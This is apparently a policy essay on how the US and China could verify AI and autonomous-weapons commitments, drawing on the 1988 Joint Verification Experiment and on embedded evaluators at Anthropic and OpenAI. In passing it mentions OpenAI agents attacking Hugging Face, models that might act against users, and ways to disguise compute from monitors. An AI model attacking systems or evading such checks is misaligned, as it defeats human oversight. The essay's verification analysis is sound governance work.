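Many states had wanted more. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes an October draft that would have started treaty negotiations, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft text by 2028. Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a text in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But the law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the convention's 128 members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The convention decides by consensus, so a few members can block what most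 want.

The legal question has been open since at least 2023, when the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, developed a draft known as the "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 did.

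Verification is further from being settled, because diplomats can't design inspections for rules they have not written. The convention also has no standing inspectorate to carry out inspections. Making the rules legally binding would not solve the problem either. A binding treaty that required "meaningful human control" without defining it would be as hard to check as Bessent's version of the Shenzhen promise. A Verifier could check more under a political declaration that defined the term and required states to keep records.

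### Is a promise worth making if nobody can check it?

One objection to such promises is that they mislead. A government that believes its rival has given up autonomous weapons may neglect its defences against them, and leaders can present an empty promise as progress. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme that the convention forbade. A rule that cannot be checked can also favour the side that breaks it, since an army that has kept its promise to forgo autonomous weapons would fight at a disadvantage when its radio links fail. CSET warned that AI arms control would "languish" without proper verification.

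A promise can change what a state does even if no outsider checks. Officers train to follow official policy, and companies build what the armed forces order. If the rules require human approval, engineers will build an approval step into the weapon, and lawyers will ask about it before the army buys the weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for example, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A promise also affects who gets the blame. Under a rule requiring human approval, the owner of the drone that struck the radar post would have to name an officer who approved the strike or admit that nobody did.

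Some evidence supports this view too. In 1995, members of the same UN convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, with no inspections, and such lasers have not become a normal weapon. But armies gave up little by accepting the ban because they had other ways to disable soldiers. Autonomous drones may be much harder to do without, especially for a side that expects jamming.

The promise is probably worth making, as long as neither government relies on it as evidence of what the other's weapons can do. Neither the United States nor China should cut its drone defences because of what Bessent said. A specific promise is less likely to mislead them, because a breach is easier to recognise and harder to explain away. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could at least publish one agreed wording there. That would show whether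 Beijing thinks it made the promise Bessent described.

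## Can verification begin before there is a treaty?

Much verification work can begin before a treaty. Governments can agree on definitions, test equipment together and open their companies to outside evaluators. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion so that the other could practise measuring it. Such work seldom shows that a state is restraining itself, because without an agreement there may be no limit to check, but it can show which measurements both sides will trust.

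### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1987 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, because they disagreed about how to verify it. The Soviet Union favoured seismology, which estimates an explosion's size from waves recorded far away. The United States proposed CORRTEX. In a 1988 statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the White House described it as the most accurate technique available. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the spreading shock wave crushes it at a speed that indicates the size of the explosion. This method requires access to the other side's test site.

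At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try both methods on real explosions. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories had met in Geneva that year to help the diplomats settle the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Scientists from both countries measured the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia, on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that Americans and Soviets had worked together at the Nevada site since April and would share the data from both methods.

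In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Their estimate had a 68 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.28 of the truth, which gives a range of about 88 to 145 kilotons. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the seismic evidence alone left about a one in eight chance that the explosion had exceeded 150 kilotons. The on-site measurement was therefore useful even though the two methods agreed.

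In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive and said the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use. According to the James Martin Center's *Lab-to-Lab*, the comparison let the two sides agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The protocol allowed both on-site and seismic measurements of larger tests.

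The experiment had a firmer baseline than AI verification has today, because the two governments had agreed on the 150-kiloton limit 14 years earlier. They were also measuring a single quantity, and neither was trying to disguise its explosion.

An AI version would have to include some cheating. Suppose an American data centre gives Chinese visitors a hash of the number of operations a job will take, then runs the job. The visitors estimate the number with their own power meters and network taps, and the Americans reveal the true figure. The Americans then repeat the job while trying to make it look smaller, and afterwards the two sides swap roles. If the estimates are within 10 percent for undisguised jobs but miss half the operations in disguised ones, negotiators will know not to base a strict cap on those instruments. Lucid's planned tests in Europe include deliberate attacks, but they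 do not involve two rival states.

### Goals, claims and three ways to check them

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It examines how the United States and China could turn goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims", and discusses three complementary ways of verifying such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and companies.

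A Verifier cannot directly check whether dangerous models are being kept from speeding up AI research without supervision. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives an example of a claim that it could check: the model running on certain chips, for instance for a company's internal research, is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Amodo is asking companies and governments which claims matter most, because some verification tools work for only one claim. Two governments could name their most important claims without promising each other anything, and engineers would then know which tools to build.

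Going by their names, the three approaches differ in what they ask one state to trust in the other.

**Oversight-based verification** relies on people and institutions. A regulator or outside evaluator might read the test results and the company's records, then report that the approved model was in use. A foreign government would have to trust that these people were honest, understood what they saw and had seen everything relevant. Inspectors also need good tools. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out that without such tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations.

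**Proof-based verification** relies on calculations that the Verifier can check. The company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a model with a particular hash passed the tests. A foreign government would no longer need to trust the regulator, but it would still need some assurance that the company used this model, not another, for its research.

**Infrastructure-based verification** relies on the chips, network equipment and buildings. A network tap might show that all the answers leaving the cluster came from the approved model. The foreign government would then have to trust the equipment, and therefore whoever made it and whoever has handled it since. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post about Cankaya's system, argues that for bitter rivals, the lack of trust has to be "built in from the bottom up".

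These weaknesses are different enough that the approaches can support each other. A tap could show that the company did not switch models after proving that the first one passed, and a whistleblower might reveal that somebody had tampered with the tap.

### Would a foreign government believe domestic oversight?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is an early form of oversight that needs no treaty. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets frontier AI companies decide how to manage risk, but requires them to disclose evidence and empowers government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. From January 2027, New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New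 York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Beijing could learn from these laws which safety rules American companies have set for themselves and, later, perhaps whether auditors thought the companies had followed them. It could also borrow the laws' definitions of a large developer and a critical incident. But none of this would show that the companies were slowing down, since a company can follow its published rules while training models as fast as it likes. State laws also do not let California or New York inspect a secret federal project.

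Beijing might doubt the auditors too. California passed another bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, notes that the evaluator METR investigated the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face using about $400,000 worth of AI credits that OpenAI paid for. This funding does not make METR's findings wrong, but a suspicious government would cite it as a reason to doubt them.

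China requires companies to register generative AI services they offer to the public. Washington could use these registrations to learn which services the Chinese authorities have accepted, but it would learn little about models that a company or the military keeps to itself. Registration may also test for something other than safety, since the Carnegie Endowment says China's early AI rules focused on controlling how AI created and spread information online, although more recent ones cover companion chatbots and AI agents.

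The US government would also wonder whether a Chinese regulator could report a violation by a favoured company. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, says that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce even national law consistently. It cites civil nuclear power as a more hopeful precedent, because Chinese agencies under Party-led ministries work alongside IAEA inspectors. Those inspectors work under a treaty, but Chinese AI regulators could start developing the same technical competence now.

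The value of a clean report depends on how likely a cheating state is to get one. Suppose Washington puts the chance that China is complying with some limit at 50 percent. A Chinese regulator would clear a compliant company 98 percent of the time but, under pressure, would also clear 90 percent of violators. Its clean report would raise Washington's estimate only to 52 percent. If an independent evaluator cleared compliant companies at the same rate but only 40 percent of violators, its clean report would raise the estimate to 71 percent, above the two-thirds threshold that made restraint worthwhile in the earlier example. These figures are invented, but they show why evaluators with better access and more independence could matter a great deal.

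### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, METR sees the evidence and publishes its conclusions. A foreign government would still lack the compute and training information it would need to check a limit on training.

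In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other AI developers. Those developers presumably include Chinese companies, so the Chinese government would have to take METR's word on the points it cared about most. METR still had the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

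OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In November it announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access in its six-week pilot is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it, although internal models are what a foreign government worried about automated AI research would most want to know about. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publicly list the access requests that OpenAI refuses.

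Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. He welcomes the project but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it if they did.

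Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any commitment to pace AI. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Some of this criticism matters less abroad, because a foreign government mainly needs accurate information and can decide on its own response. But it would also worry that the US government could pressure an American nonprofit, so evaluators from a third country might help.

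The evaluators could also publish a hash of each unredacted report. If a treaty later gave foreign inspectors access to the original, they could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since.

### Building confidence, and in what order

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps to increase transparency and communication between rivals and so reduce the risk of accidental conflict. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the US-China dialogue and incident channel in this category. She argues that they are not arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement.

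*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests starting with exchanges of testing methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually exploring whether countries could recognise each other's results. Its levels of verification start with reviews of safety commitments and compliance records, followed by checks of model behaviour, and then exploratory work on hardware checks and audits that protect private data. The table lists these and other proposed steps roughly from easiest to hardest.

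| Step | What it could leave for a later agreement | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Agreed criteria for a serious incident, and deadlines for a response | Incidents that a government keeps quiet |
| Shared definitions | Words that both sides can use to write limits | Whether anyone observes a limit |
| Joint exercises | Experience of handling a real emergency | How either side would act if it were at fault |
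| Joint evaluations of models | Tests that both sides understand | What unreleased models can do |
| Joint testing of equipment | Known error rates and common faults | What the equipment would find at other sites |
| Mutual recognition of results | Practice in relying on the other side's evidence | Whether the tests measure the real danger |

Scholars have already done some work on definitions. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua collection on AI in the two countries, report that each side has published three studies of AI terms. The governments, however, do not yet use the same word for the subject of their dialogue. Lonergan's account of the September summit shows that the American summary refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to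 "AI".

Joint exercises would test whether the incident channel works. Officials might rehearse a case in which AI agents of unknown origin attack banks in both countries, and see who answers the call, how quickly, and what each side is willing to reveal. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* similarly proposes specialist contact points across borders and later evaluations of how well emergency cooperation has worked.

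Some steps do not need the other government's consent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses. Krawec thinks the easiest to copy is the agency's database of public information, which collects news, official documents, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend as little as five minutes a day checking the entries. Independent researchers could build an AI version that also included patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by companies as only moderately feasible, because it depends on their willingness to report.

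Krawec considers confidential inventories of data-centre hardware unrealistic for now, because they would require an international body with the power to demand them. That may be too pessimistic for an agreement between two states. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged inventories of their missile launchers directly, without such a body, for the second SALT treaty, which never came into force. The United States and China could begin by exchanging inventories for a few commercial sites.

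Joint testing of verification equipment should probably start early, despite its difficulty, because good equipment may take years to develop. Soviet and American scientists tested equipment together in 1988, before their governments trusted each other's laboratories. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for them.

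### Staging, leaks and substitutes for limits

Voluntary steps can be taken just for show. A government could show visitors a showcase data centre, sign a list of definitions and carry on as before. American officials might suspect Beijing of this, and Chinese officials could have similar suspicions about American companies that choose what their evaluators may publish. Chinese scholars have also called for evidence, including Dong (2026) in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, but this does not commit their government to providing any.

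Some steps are harder to fake than others. A guided tour reveals little if the host chose the site because there was nothing there to hide. A power meter test at such a site can still show how well the meter works, provided that the visitors bring their own equipment and choose some of the computing jobs. Neither side should treat the result as evidence about the host's other data centres.

Cooperation can also reveal sensitive information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This gives China as much reason to say little as it gives the United States to attend. Even rival American companies find such cooperation difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic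 and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models.

The risk of rivals cooperating on AI safety depends on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers verification mechanisms one of the more suitable areas. Engineers can test a network tap with old chips and an openly available model, which reveals nothing about either country's best systems. They would still learn what the tap fails to detect, and could tell colleagues who might want to evade it. But it would be worse to discover such a flaw after signing a treaty that depended on the tap.

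The most serious danger may be that these steps replace limits. Leaders can announce a dialogue, a hotline and a joint exercise, and then feel less pressure to agree to constraints. The history of nuclear testing gives this concern some support. The Joint Verification Experiment helped bring into force a treaty that let both countries keep testing bombs of up to 150 kilotons. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996 and is still not in force.

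The governments had agreed in advance that the experiment was meant to make a particular treaty ratifiable. Washington and Beijing could similarly name the limit they want to be able to check and set a date for deciding whether to adopt it. They would need to move faster than their predecessors, who took eight months to carry out the first explosion and about three years to bring the treaty into force. If Trump and Xi agreed to joint tests this December and kept to that schedule, the first test would take place in August 2027 and a verified limit would take effect around the end of 2029. They could save time by negotiating the limit while the engineers test the equipment.
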